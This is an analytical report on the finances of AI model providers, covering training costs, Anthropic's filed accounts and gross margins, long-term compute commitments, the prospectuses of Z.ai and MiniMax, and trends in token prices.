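Computing is also only part of research spending. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's research spending in 2025 at $15 billion: $8.3 billion for research computing, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data, and about $1 billion for offices, networking and other items.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error.

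Denain and Wu's method can turn 10²⁶ operations into an approximate price:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H800 chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips average a quarter of that speed and cost $2 an hour each, the training run costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for speed and price give $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run that included a lot of it would cost more.

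Anthropic's total computing bill is much larger. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. That leaves at least $5.9 billion, mostly for research, which is enough for 26 runs at $225 million each. But Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have cost considerably more.

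凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of recent progress to better algorithms. This makes development spending harder to recover if rivals can learn the same methods. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who knows which experiments worked can skip the failures and copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, even though Z.ai is also a follower.

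### Whole years instead of single models

Comparing one year's research spending with the next year's gross profit avoids having to divide that spending among particular models. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and earned $5.57 billion in gross profit in 2025, so it recovered 71%. To recover the $19.18 billion it spent in 2025 from its expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion, it would need a gross margin of 55%. That is possible, but well above either gross margin figure for 2025. Gross profit also has to cover marketing and administration, which cost OpenAI $7.3 billion in 2025.

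Anthropic does much better on this test. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $7 billion in 2025 on everything except serving its models, including research computing and staff. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $17 billion. At its 2025 gross margin of 40%, that would give $6.8 billion of gross profit, nearly enough to cover the $7 billion. The actual margin was probably higher, since *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue that quarter on all its computing, including training.

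So Amodei's claim looks right for the money Anthropic spent in 2025, although some of the 2026 revenue came from newer research. Anthropic differs from OpenAI mainly because its revenue grew faster. OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When revenue grows that fast, last year's research spending is small compared with this year's revenue. If growth slows while research spending keeps rising, the same company could fail to earn it back a year later.

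### Why a loss on one model may be worth taking

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and help the company raise funds for a more profitable successor, and part of its research remains useful. They also expect new revenue from advertising and business customers, and lower serving costs from better algorithms. Competition might weaken if one company pulls ahead or if providers specialise in different kinds of work.

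They compare AI companies to Uber, which accumulated a $32.5 billion deficit over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. The comparison shows that investors can wait a long time for profits, but it is less helpful for judging whether AI companies will eventually make them. Much of Uber's spending built a network of drivers and riders that made the service more useful as it grew. A model provider's customers may leave within months if it stops improving its product, so it has to continue spending to keep them.

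Obsolete argues more generally that a company that makes money on each customer can eventually grow enough to cover even very high fixed costs, while one that loses money on each customer loses more as it grows. This is a good reason to care about positive gross margins, but it assumes that fixed costs grow more slowly than gross profit, and research spending at these companies has been growing very quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

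### When research spending stops growing

Amodei expects the losses to end once training costs level off. In his example on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a provider spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for research and half for serving. The serving half supports $150 billion in revenue, leaving a $50 billion profit. If customers need only $30 billion of serving capacity, revenue falls to $90 billion and the provider loses $10 billion, although it has more computing left for research.

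The example implies that a provider's revenue covers its computing bill if its gross margin is at least as high as research's share of that bill, assuming that serving is its only cost of revenue. The table applies this rule to figures from Epoch AI and from Sevilla and colleagues.

| | Research's share of computing | Margin after serving costs | Revenue per dollar of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
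| Amodei's example | 50% | 67% | $1.50 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 49% | 33% | $0.77 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | $0.66 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 28% | $0.29 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 67% | $0.14 |

None of the four companies passed this test in 2025. Z.ai had the same margin as the provider in Amodei's example, but it used nearly all its computing for research. Anthropic passed in the third quarter of 2026, when it earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure.

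Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that a provider can't hold research at half, because if more research produces a better model, competition should push it to spend more. Amodei replied that the returns diminish, because raising research's share from 50 to 70% gives only 1.4 times as much research computing, and the money might be better spent elsewhere. Patel also argued that a provider that stopped training new models would keep its margin for only about two months, because customers would soon have something better to buy. Amodei agreed that research must continue and disputed only how fast its cost would grow. Even in his view, research is a permanent running cost, so a mature provider would need a gross margin well above 50% to earn a good profit.

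The supply of chips may force spending to level off. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. OpenAI's spending hasn't levelled off yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending and $15 billion more than its expected revenue.

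## What the accounts of listed model providers show

Anthropic first published its accounts on 26 October 2026, in the registration statement for its stock market listing, and added third-quarter results a week later. Two much smaller Chinese providers, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong in January. Investors can sue a company over false figures in such documents, so these accounts are more reliable than leaks and investor presentations. But each company decides how to divide its computing costs between serving customers and research, and its gross margin depends heavily on that choice.

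Auditors must check the annual figures in an American registration statement, but Anthropic's 2026 quarterly figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

### Revenue and the computing bill

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table's figures come from the amended filing, as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic*.

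| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue left after that expense | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.731 billion | about $3.4 billion | 28% | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.555 billion | about $5.6 billion | 52% | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | 42% | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half. The table splits this total between quarters using the ratio of second-quarter revenue to that quarter's computing expense, which was 2.08. Anthropic therefore spent about $0.48 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

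The percentages in the table are not gross margins, because the expense includes training. Suppose a provider has $100 of revenue and spends $48 on computing, with $13 going to serving customers and $35 to research. It also spends $2 on customer support. It has 52% of its revenue left after all computing, but its gross margin is 85%, because only the $13 and the $2 are subtracted.

Anthropic's gross margin was very likely above 28%, 52% and 42% in the three quarters. It would have been lower only if support, payment fees and other delivery costs came to more than all its research computing. The drop from 52% to 42% could have come from a big training run, so it doesn't show that serving customers became less profitable. The percentages also leave out researchers' pay, marketing and administration, so they are a poor guide to overall profit.

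Anthropic's net loss is even less useful for this purpose. It lost $104 billion in nine months, more than three times its revenue, but $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Parekh finds another $8.8 billion of such losses in the first half. Interest income, by contrast, reduces the net loss. Kedrosky (2026) notes in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion of interest in the first half, more than its operating loss of $693 million, and he expects that income to disappear as Anthropic spends its cash.

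### The 85% margin

The day after the filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a much higher figure, well above the SaaS benchmark of about 76%. The headline doesn't show which costs were deducted to reach 85%.

The likeliest explanation is simple division. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives Anthropic's cost of revenue for the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.28 billion:

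(16.28 − 2.4) ÷ 16.28 = 85%

If that is where the headline came from, 85% is an ordinary gross margin for six months. The match could be a coincidence. Either way, the headline adds no independent evidence, and the argument must depend on the $2.4 billion.

That number needs checking too, because Kahn also writes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the same period, which can't be right when the whole computing bill was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research budget, including salaries.

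The $2.4 billion figure for delivery costs is better supported. Downing reported separately that less than a third of the first-half computing bill went to serving customers, which means less than $3 billion and a margin after serving costs of at least 82%. The figure also fits Anthropic's total operating costs of $17 billion for the half-year. Subtracting $2.4 billion for delivery and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion for marketing and administration, which is believable for a company that sells almost half its output through cloud companies and has to pay them for it.

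Those payments are the main reason to be careful when comparing Anthropic with a software company. Before the accounts became public, Futurum Group said Anthropic recorded the full price of sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as revenue, and the cloud companies' share as a marketing cost. Lorica puts these sales at 48% of first-half revenue. The next table shows how the gross margin changes under other accounting treatments, assuming, for illustration, that the cloud companies keep a fifth of each sale.

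| Treatment of the first half of 2026 | Gross margin |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of revenue of $2.4 billion | 85% |
| Cloud companies' share added to cost of revenue | 76% |
| Cloud companies' share taken off revenue instead | 84% |
| Another $1 billion of computing counted as serving | 79% |
| The whole computing bill counted as serving | 45% |

Anthropic's gross margin in early 2026 was at or above that of a typical listed SaaS company, unless Anthropic recorded several billion dollars of serving costs in another category. Counting the cloud companies' share as a cost of delivery would lower the margin only to the SaaS median.

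The best reason for doubt is how quickly costs fell relative to revenue. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was about 12%. Cost of revenue therefore fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents in twelve months.

A sixfold fall is large but possible. By the hardware calculations, one generation of chips could make the same model's tokens 7 to 20 times cheaper to produce. DeepSeek's theoretical margin was also about 85%. Revenue grew fourteenfold, and chips cost less per token when they are busy, so better use of capacity would help too.

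Some of the fall could also come from a change in how Anthropic classifies its computing costs. Research used 60% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If all of the $2.4 billion was computing, research and other uses took 73% in the first half of 2026. If the share had stayed at 60%, serving would have cost $3.6 billion and the gross margin would have been 78%. Anthropic may have expanded its research faster than its service, but the totals don't show whether it did that or changed its classification. They also don't show where it records the computing for people who use Claude, its chatbot, without paying.

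PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing costs to estimate a much lower gross margin, 44% for the second quarter. In May, Anthropic had told investors to expect it to spend 56 cents on computing per dollar of revenue that quarter, which leaves 44 cents. PitchBook's estimate therefore probably includes training costs. The filed figures would raise it to 52%, which is still a lower bound on the gross margin and isn't comparable with a SaaS company's.

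### How accurate the leaks were

The filing also provides a check on the figures that circulated before it. The 2025 leaks below come from *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation, and would deserve little weight on their own. The forecasts for the second quarter of 2026 are those Anthropic gave investors in May.

| Item | Before the filing | From the filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
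| 2025 revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.585 billion |
| 2025 computing | $6.8 billion | about $7.4 billion |
| First-quarter revenue, 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.731 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue, 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion |
| Second-quarter operating profit, 2026 | $559 million | $974 million |
| Second-quarter computing per dollar of revenue | 56 cents | 48 cents |

Anthropic's leaked revenue for 2025 was within 2% of the filed figure. The leaks also put spending on computing for training at $4.1 billion, and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue implies at most another $2.7 billion for serving. That makes at most $6.8 billion, about $0.6 billion less than the filed total of roughly $7.4 billion. The filed total combines $4.381 billion for the first nine months with roughly $3 billion for the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that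 Anthropic earned 67 to 69 cents per dollar of computing in that quarter. The difference between the totals could be computing for free users or Anthropic's own staff, which the leaked figures might not include.

The leaked gross margin of 40% is harder to test. If the margin was 12% in the first half of 2025, it must have been about 49% in the second half to average 40% over the year. That is plausible for a margin rising towards 85%, so it supports the leak but doesn't prove it. The leaked loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation can't be compared with the filed net loss of $7.7 billion, which includes financing costs.

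Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter was too low, even though the company made it halfway through the quarter. Fortune (2026) was still citing that forecast in mid-August, a day before *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported the actual figure. The low forecast isn't surprising, because a company that plans to sell shares has good reason to set targets it can beat.

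Outsiders were less careful. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit, but Anthropic made a loss. The economist DeLong says the prediction assumed fast revenue growth, much higher gross margins and other costs that rise more slowly than revenue. Those assumptions were fairly accurate, since Anthropic would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion without a $2 billion charge for charitable donations.

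### From a profit to a loss in one quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion. Computing accounted for $4.3 billion of the cost increase, and the non-cash charge for matching employees' gifts to charity accounted for $2 billion. Other costs rose by about $0.6 billion.

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the donation charge and on $5 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments. Such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multiyear contracts, according to the filing, as quoted by Rijo.

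The $5 billion is the full price of the short-term computing, and Anthropic could have saved only part of it by ordering earlier. The filing doesn't give that amount, but we can estimate it. If computing had taken the same 48% of revenue as in the second quarter, it would have cost $8.15 billion instead of $9.86 billion. Saving that $1.7 billion would have turned the $567 million loss into a profit of $1.1 billion.

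If higher prices explain all of that difference, Anthropic paid $5 billion for capacity that would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, a premium of about 50%. A premium that large is believable when some companies charge twice as much as others for the same chip. More training could explain part of the difference instead. But even a 13% premium would account for the whole operating loss, because the loss was small compared with the $5 billion.

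Anthropic could therefore have stayed in profit by avoiding either cost, but only the computing cost affects the economics of selling models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives adjusted figures that leave out the donations and employees' shares. The adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but adjusted profit grew from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion because sales were much higher.

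Renting expensive capacity to serve customers can make sense. Anthropic spent about 15 cents to deliver each dollar of revenue in the first half. If short-term computing costs twice as much, delivery costs 30 cents, and each extra dollar of revenue still leaves 70 cents before marketing and other costs. This calculation doesn't apply to training, which brings in nothing until customers use the new model. The effect on third-quarter gross margin depends on how Anthropic divided the $5 billion between serving customers and training, which it hasn't disclosed. If all of it went to serving customers, the gross margin was at most 71%.

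Long contracts are cheaper partly because they help owners of chips and data centres borrow money. Epoch AI explains that a long lease commits the tenant to steady payments, so banks, insurers and credit funds will lend against it, with the hardware as collateral. An owner who rents for a few months will want a higher price because it risks not finding another tenant afterwards, whereas under a long lease Anthropic takes on that risk.

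### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic has taken on a great deal of that risk. By the amended filing of 2 November, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra gives the timing:

| Period | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| From then to the end of 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| 2031 to 2045, almost all of the rest | $447.9 billion |

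The middle row averages about $116 billion a year. Earlier reports gave lower totals because they counted fewer contracts and Anthropic kept signing new ones. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. Parekh also lists about $161 billion in five-year leases, through the chip company Broadcom, for systems that use Google's chips.

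Many of these are take-or-pay commitments. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that.

Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. On 30 September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future contracted revenue, about a fifth of what it must pay for computing in the following year. It has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that commit to several years of minimum spending.

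When Casado and Bornstein compared AI companies with SaaS in 2020, they treated computing as a variable cost, one that grows and shrinks with use. That fits a provider that rents chips by the hour and can return them when customers leave. A five-year lease is closer to a fixed cost, like a factory's rent, because the provider still owes it if customers leave. Anthropic is also starting to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate, according to Tully. Owning chips makes their cost even harder to reduce when demand falls, though Anthropic had spent only $482 million on equipment and similar investments in the first half.

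The table compares the $69.8 billion in payments with different amounts of revenue over the same 12 months, counting the payments as that year's computing expense. The actual expense could differ, because accountants may spread the cost of some leases over other years and Anthropic may rent more computing capacity at short notice.

| Revenue over 12 months | Equivalent to | Revenue left after $69.8 billion |
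| --- | --- | --- |
| $68 billion | No growth from the third quarter | −3% |
| $80 billion | No growth from the end of October | 13% |
| $120 billion | Computing at its third-quarter share of revenue | 42% |
| $145 billion | Computing at its second-quarter share | 52% |

Anthropic therefore needs to grow a lot to keep its finances from worsening. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. If it keeps growing at that rate, revenue for the 12 months would be roughly $115 billion, about 39% of which would remain after computing costs. That is slightly worse than in the third quarter.

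Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning about its revenue: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". The slowdown is a reason to take this warning seriously, although companies also warn of many unlikely events.

### If demand falls

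If Anthropic's revenue fell 30% below its third-quarter level because customers used its models less, and its computing bill stayed the same, the share of revenue left after computing costs would drop from 42% to 17%. Its quarterly operating result before donation charges would go from a profit of $1.4 billion to a loss of more than $3 billion, even allowing for smaller payments to cloud companies.

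A large fall in revenue would lower the gross margin only slightly. If delivery costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue and that cost is fixed, a 30% fall in revenue raises it to 21 cents per dollar and lowers the gross margin from 85% to 79%. Moving idle chips to research, as OpenAI does, would hide even that small drop. A company in serious trouble could therefore keep reporting a higher gross margin than most software companies.

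Losing a given amount of revenue would hurt Anthropic more if the cause were lower prices rather than lost customers. Anthropic could divert the chips that departing customers had used to research. If prices fell instead, customers would keep using those chips and might use more, so Anthropic might have to rent extra capacity. Nolan reports that new models and contract discounts had already lowered revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter.

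Fixed commitments also make a price war more likely, because a provider with idle chips can gain by selling below full cost. If several providers have ordered too much capacity, contracts running into the 2030s could make the glut last for years.

Anthropic's revenue could fall sharply without the whole market collapsing. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none provided more than 10%. Sacra also reports the company's estimate that 5 to 7% of revenue came from customers who broke its rules, and enforcing those rules would reduce its sales.

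Anthropic has time to adjust. At the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its commitments for the next year. If it can cancel 30% of those commitments, in line with Tully's proportion for the larger contracts, it would still have to pay $49 billion that year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, 28% of it would still remain after computing costs. The danger is greater from late 2027, when committed payments average $116 billion a year and Anthropic may have less cash.

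Cutting research could lose customers. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Anthropic doesn't break down its gross margin by type of product. The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, do so in their Hong Kong prospectuses. Gross margins differ much more between products within each company than between the two companies. The figures cover the first half of 2025 for Z.ai and the first nine months of 2025 for MiniMax.

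| Business | Share of the company's revenue | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai, models installed on customers' premises | 85% | 59% |
| Z.ai, models sold through its cloud service | 15% | about 0% |
| MiniMax, consumer apps | 71% | 5% |
| MiniMax, model access and other services for businesses | 29% | 69% |
| **Z.ai, total** | **100%** | **50%** |
| **MiniMax, total** | **100%** | **23%** |

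Z.ai's main business is close to traditional software. It installs a model in the customer's own data centre, so the customer can run it without renting Z.ai's chips for each answer. But every installation takes engineers' time, which helps explain why the margin on this business was 59%, below the 76% of a typical SaaS company. Z.ai's margin after serving costs alone was 67%, according to Epoch AI's figures. Its total gross margin was 50%, so other delivery costs, presumably including those engineers, took another 17% of revenue.

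MiniMax's consumer apps include Talkie, in which people chat with invented characters, and the video generator Hailuo. Only a small fraction of users pay, and as with ChatGPT, their payments have to cover the computing for everyone else. After paying for that computing, MiniMax had almost nothing left. If it recorded the cost of free users' computing as marketing, as OpenAI probably does, its apps would show a far higher gross margin.

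Selling model access to developers through an interface (an API) is the business most like Anthropic's. MiniMax's gross margin on these sales was 69%, while Z.ai's was about zero. Z.ai sold mostly within China, where rivals were giving away or heavily discounting similar models, whereas MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad and also sold video and speech models. Scale may have mattered too, since Z.ai's cloud revenue for the half-year was only about $4 million, and it is hard to keep a cluster of chips busy with so little demand. Two companies are too few to show which of these differences explains the gap, but their accounts do show that API margins can vary widely between providers.

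Both companies' full-year 2025 results moved in the directions these figures suggested. MiniMax's gross margin rose to about 25%. Z.ai's margin on its cloud service rose to about 19% as the service grew, but its overall margin fell to 41%. This was because the margin on installed models dropped to about 49% and the less profitable cloud service grew from 15% to about 26% of revenue. Z.ai's overall margin can therefore keep falling while its cloud margin rises, because the company is becoming more like other model providers, with more of its revenue coming from the cloud.

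In the periods covered by their prospectuses, Z.ai spent more than eight times its revenue on research and development, and MiniMax more than three times. Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026, if the $9.7 billion is its full research budget. Even with Anthropic's 85% gross margin, Z.ai and MiniMax would have lost several dollars for every dollar of revenue.

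## What token prices show

Few model providers publish accounts, but nearly all of them publish their prices, and those have fallen a long way. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020. In February 2025, Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model. It is tempting to treat this 600-fold fall as proof that models are turning into a commodity. But "the price of AI" can mean three things, which don't always move together:

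- The price of a fixed level of capability, such as the cheapest model that scores as well as GPT-4 on a given test.
- The price of the best model on sale.
- The cost of finishing a task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses.

Suppose a company uses AI to fix software bugs. In the first year, the best model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens per bug. A year later, a small model does the same work with the same number of tokens for $1 per million. The new best model costs $15 per million. It uses 100,000 tokens per bug because it reasons at length and checks its work.

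| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the first year's best performance, per million tokens | $10 | $1 | −90% |
| Price of the best model, per million tokens | $10 | $15 | +50% |
| Cost of fixing a bug with the best model | $0.20 | $1.50 | +650% |

A company that always buys the best quality now pays 75 times as much per bug as a company satisfied with the first year's quality, which pays 2 cents.

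### A fixed level of capability

Epoch AI measured the first of these prices. It took the scores of well-known models on six standard tests and recorded the cheapest later models that did at least as well. The table shows the results for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. Each price is an average that gives the input token price three times the weight of the output token price.

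| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI's trend line through these prices falls 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. Nearly all of the drop in these prices came in the first 14 months, and over the next seven months the price fell by one cent. Epoch AI also warns that the fastest declines were recent and may not continue.

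The choice of test matters just as much. In May 2024 a buyer could match GPT-4 on the science questions for $0.13, but matching it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $2.19, or 17 times as much. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched GPT-4 on the science questions but did worse on MMLU. A price based on a single test can therefore make an older model look much cheaper to replace than it was.

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline, of five- to tenfold a year. They measured the price of running a whole test instead of the price per token, so a model that wrote longer answers counted as more expensive. The price of reaching the top band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the bottom band. This may be because prices drop quickly when rivals first match a new capability, then settle near the cost of serving it. More efficient designs for large models could also explain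 the difference.

Token prices can also rise while the cost of a task falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

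### Cheap, middling and top models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, published in March 2026, tracks what providers charge for cheap, mid-range and top models, regardless of what those models can do. This is like tracking the price of a mid-range laptop, which may change little from year to year while the laptops get faster. The paper uses the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 hand-collected prices from 2020 to 2026.

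The paper fits a curve to the hand-collected prices in each tier, assuming that the price halves at regular intervals. Its title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a price that halves in less than two years is changing faster than Moore's law describes.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Number of prices | Time to halve | Fall per year | Variation the curve explains |
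| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

These declines are far smaller than Epoch AI's because the paper doesn't hold quality fixed. A buyer of a cheap model pays about half as much as a year earlier and gets a better model.

The curves fit poorly. The tiers are also defined by price, so a flagship model that drops below $5 no longer counts as a flagship, and flagship prices can't show a large fall. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's top model in early 2024, cost $15 per million input tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $4, which would put it in the middle tier. The paper also applies its definitions inconsistently, naming GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 launch price to illustrate the decline of the middle tier. Moving the expensive early models into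 the flagship tier would make the measured decline faster for flagships and slower for the middle tier.

Still, a simple check gives a similar result for the best models. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, using Epoch AI's mix of input and output. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top publicly available model in September 2026, costs $20 on the same mix. That means the price halved about every 3.8 years, close to the paper's 3.59. The price didn't fall smoothly in between, since OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and $150 for o1-pro.

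### The premium for reasoning

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the high price of flagship models to the ones that reason before they answer. For each quarter, it divides the average input price of these reasoning models by the average for other models.

| Quarter | Reasoning model | Its price | Average price of other models | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2024 | o1-preview | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
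| Fourth, 2024 | o1 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
| First, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| Second, 2025 | o3 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

The average of the four ratios is 31.5, but it falls to 14 without the first quarter's ratio of 83, which compares o1-preview with a group of very cheap models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without reasoning, cost $5 at its launch in May 2024, so o1-preview cost three times as much as the model that many of its buyers would otherwise have used. Buyers did pay extra for reasoning, but 31.5 is a poor estimate of how much.

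R1's price is more informative than the average because R1 had matched o1 and was priced 96% lower. The paper concludes that o1's premium came from market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's figures support this, since its theoretical margin at R1's prices was 84.5%. But o1 may have been a much larger model, so those figures don't show what it cost to serve.

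OpenAI's next prices fit the theory that a provider can charge extra for as long as its model is better. Competition removed the premium from the level of reasoning that a rival could match, and within days of R1's release OpenAI launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10. The premium returned in the second quarter, when OpenAI charged $10 for the stronger o3, 18 times the price of R1.

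### Whether competition took over in May 2024

The paper also finds a break in the price trend on 1 May 2024. It argues that technology drove prices down before that date and that competition drove them down faster afterwards.

The evidence for the break is a Chow test, which compares one trend line through all the prices with separate lines for the periods before and after a chosen date. The test used 16 prices from before the break and 44 from after it. Its statistic was 5.74, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in 200 times if the date had been chosen in advance. But the paper tried every possible date and kept the one with the highest statistic, which makes a high value much more likely to occur by chance. Searching for the date raises the 5% significance threshold from about 3.2 to about 5.9, so the result falls just short of significance. A break on 1 July 2024 gave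 a statistic almost as high, at 5.29.

Even a definite break in the price trend wouldn't show what caused it. The paper points to three launches: GPT-4o at $5, DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 and GPT-4o-mini at $0.15. All three increased competition, but the new models were probably also cheaper to run. The sample changed too, because many of the later prices are for small, cheap models of a kind that hardly existed before.

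The paper's other results don't favour competition either:

- Its productivity index, which measures how much quality a dollar buys, rose 4.1-fold during 2024, and the paper credits new technology for almost all of it. In the following year the index rose only 3.5%, which is odd if a price war had just begun.
- Its measure of market concentration fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2026, with no sudden change in mid-2024. This measure is rough because the paper had to estimate market shares without sales data.

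The productivity index can't prove that technology was the cause, because it is calculated from prices. If a provider halved its profit and changed nothing else, the index would record a technical advance. The paper's separate breakdown of costs gives better hardware a share of −0.9%. That is hard to accept because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, although most of that growth came after mid-2024. Competition may well have intensified in May 2024, but these prices alone can't distinguish its effect from that of lower serving costs.

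### List prices in late 2026

The table gives prices per million tokens. The prices for the three most expensive Claude models come from Sacra, and DeepSeek's August price comes from the software developer Willison (2026). The rest come from Artificial Analysis.

| Level | Model | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Upper middle | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
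| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Middle | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Cheap | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Cheap | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
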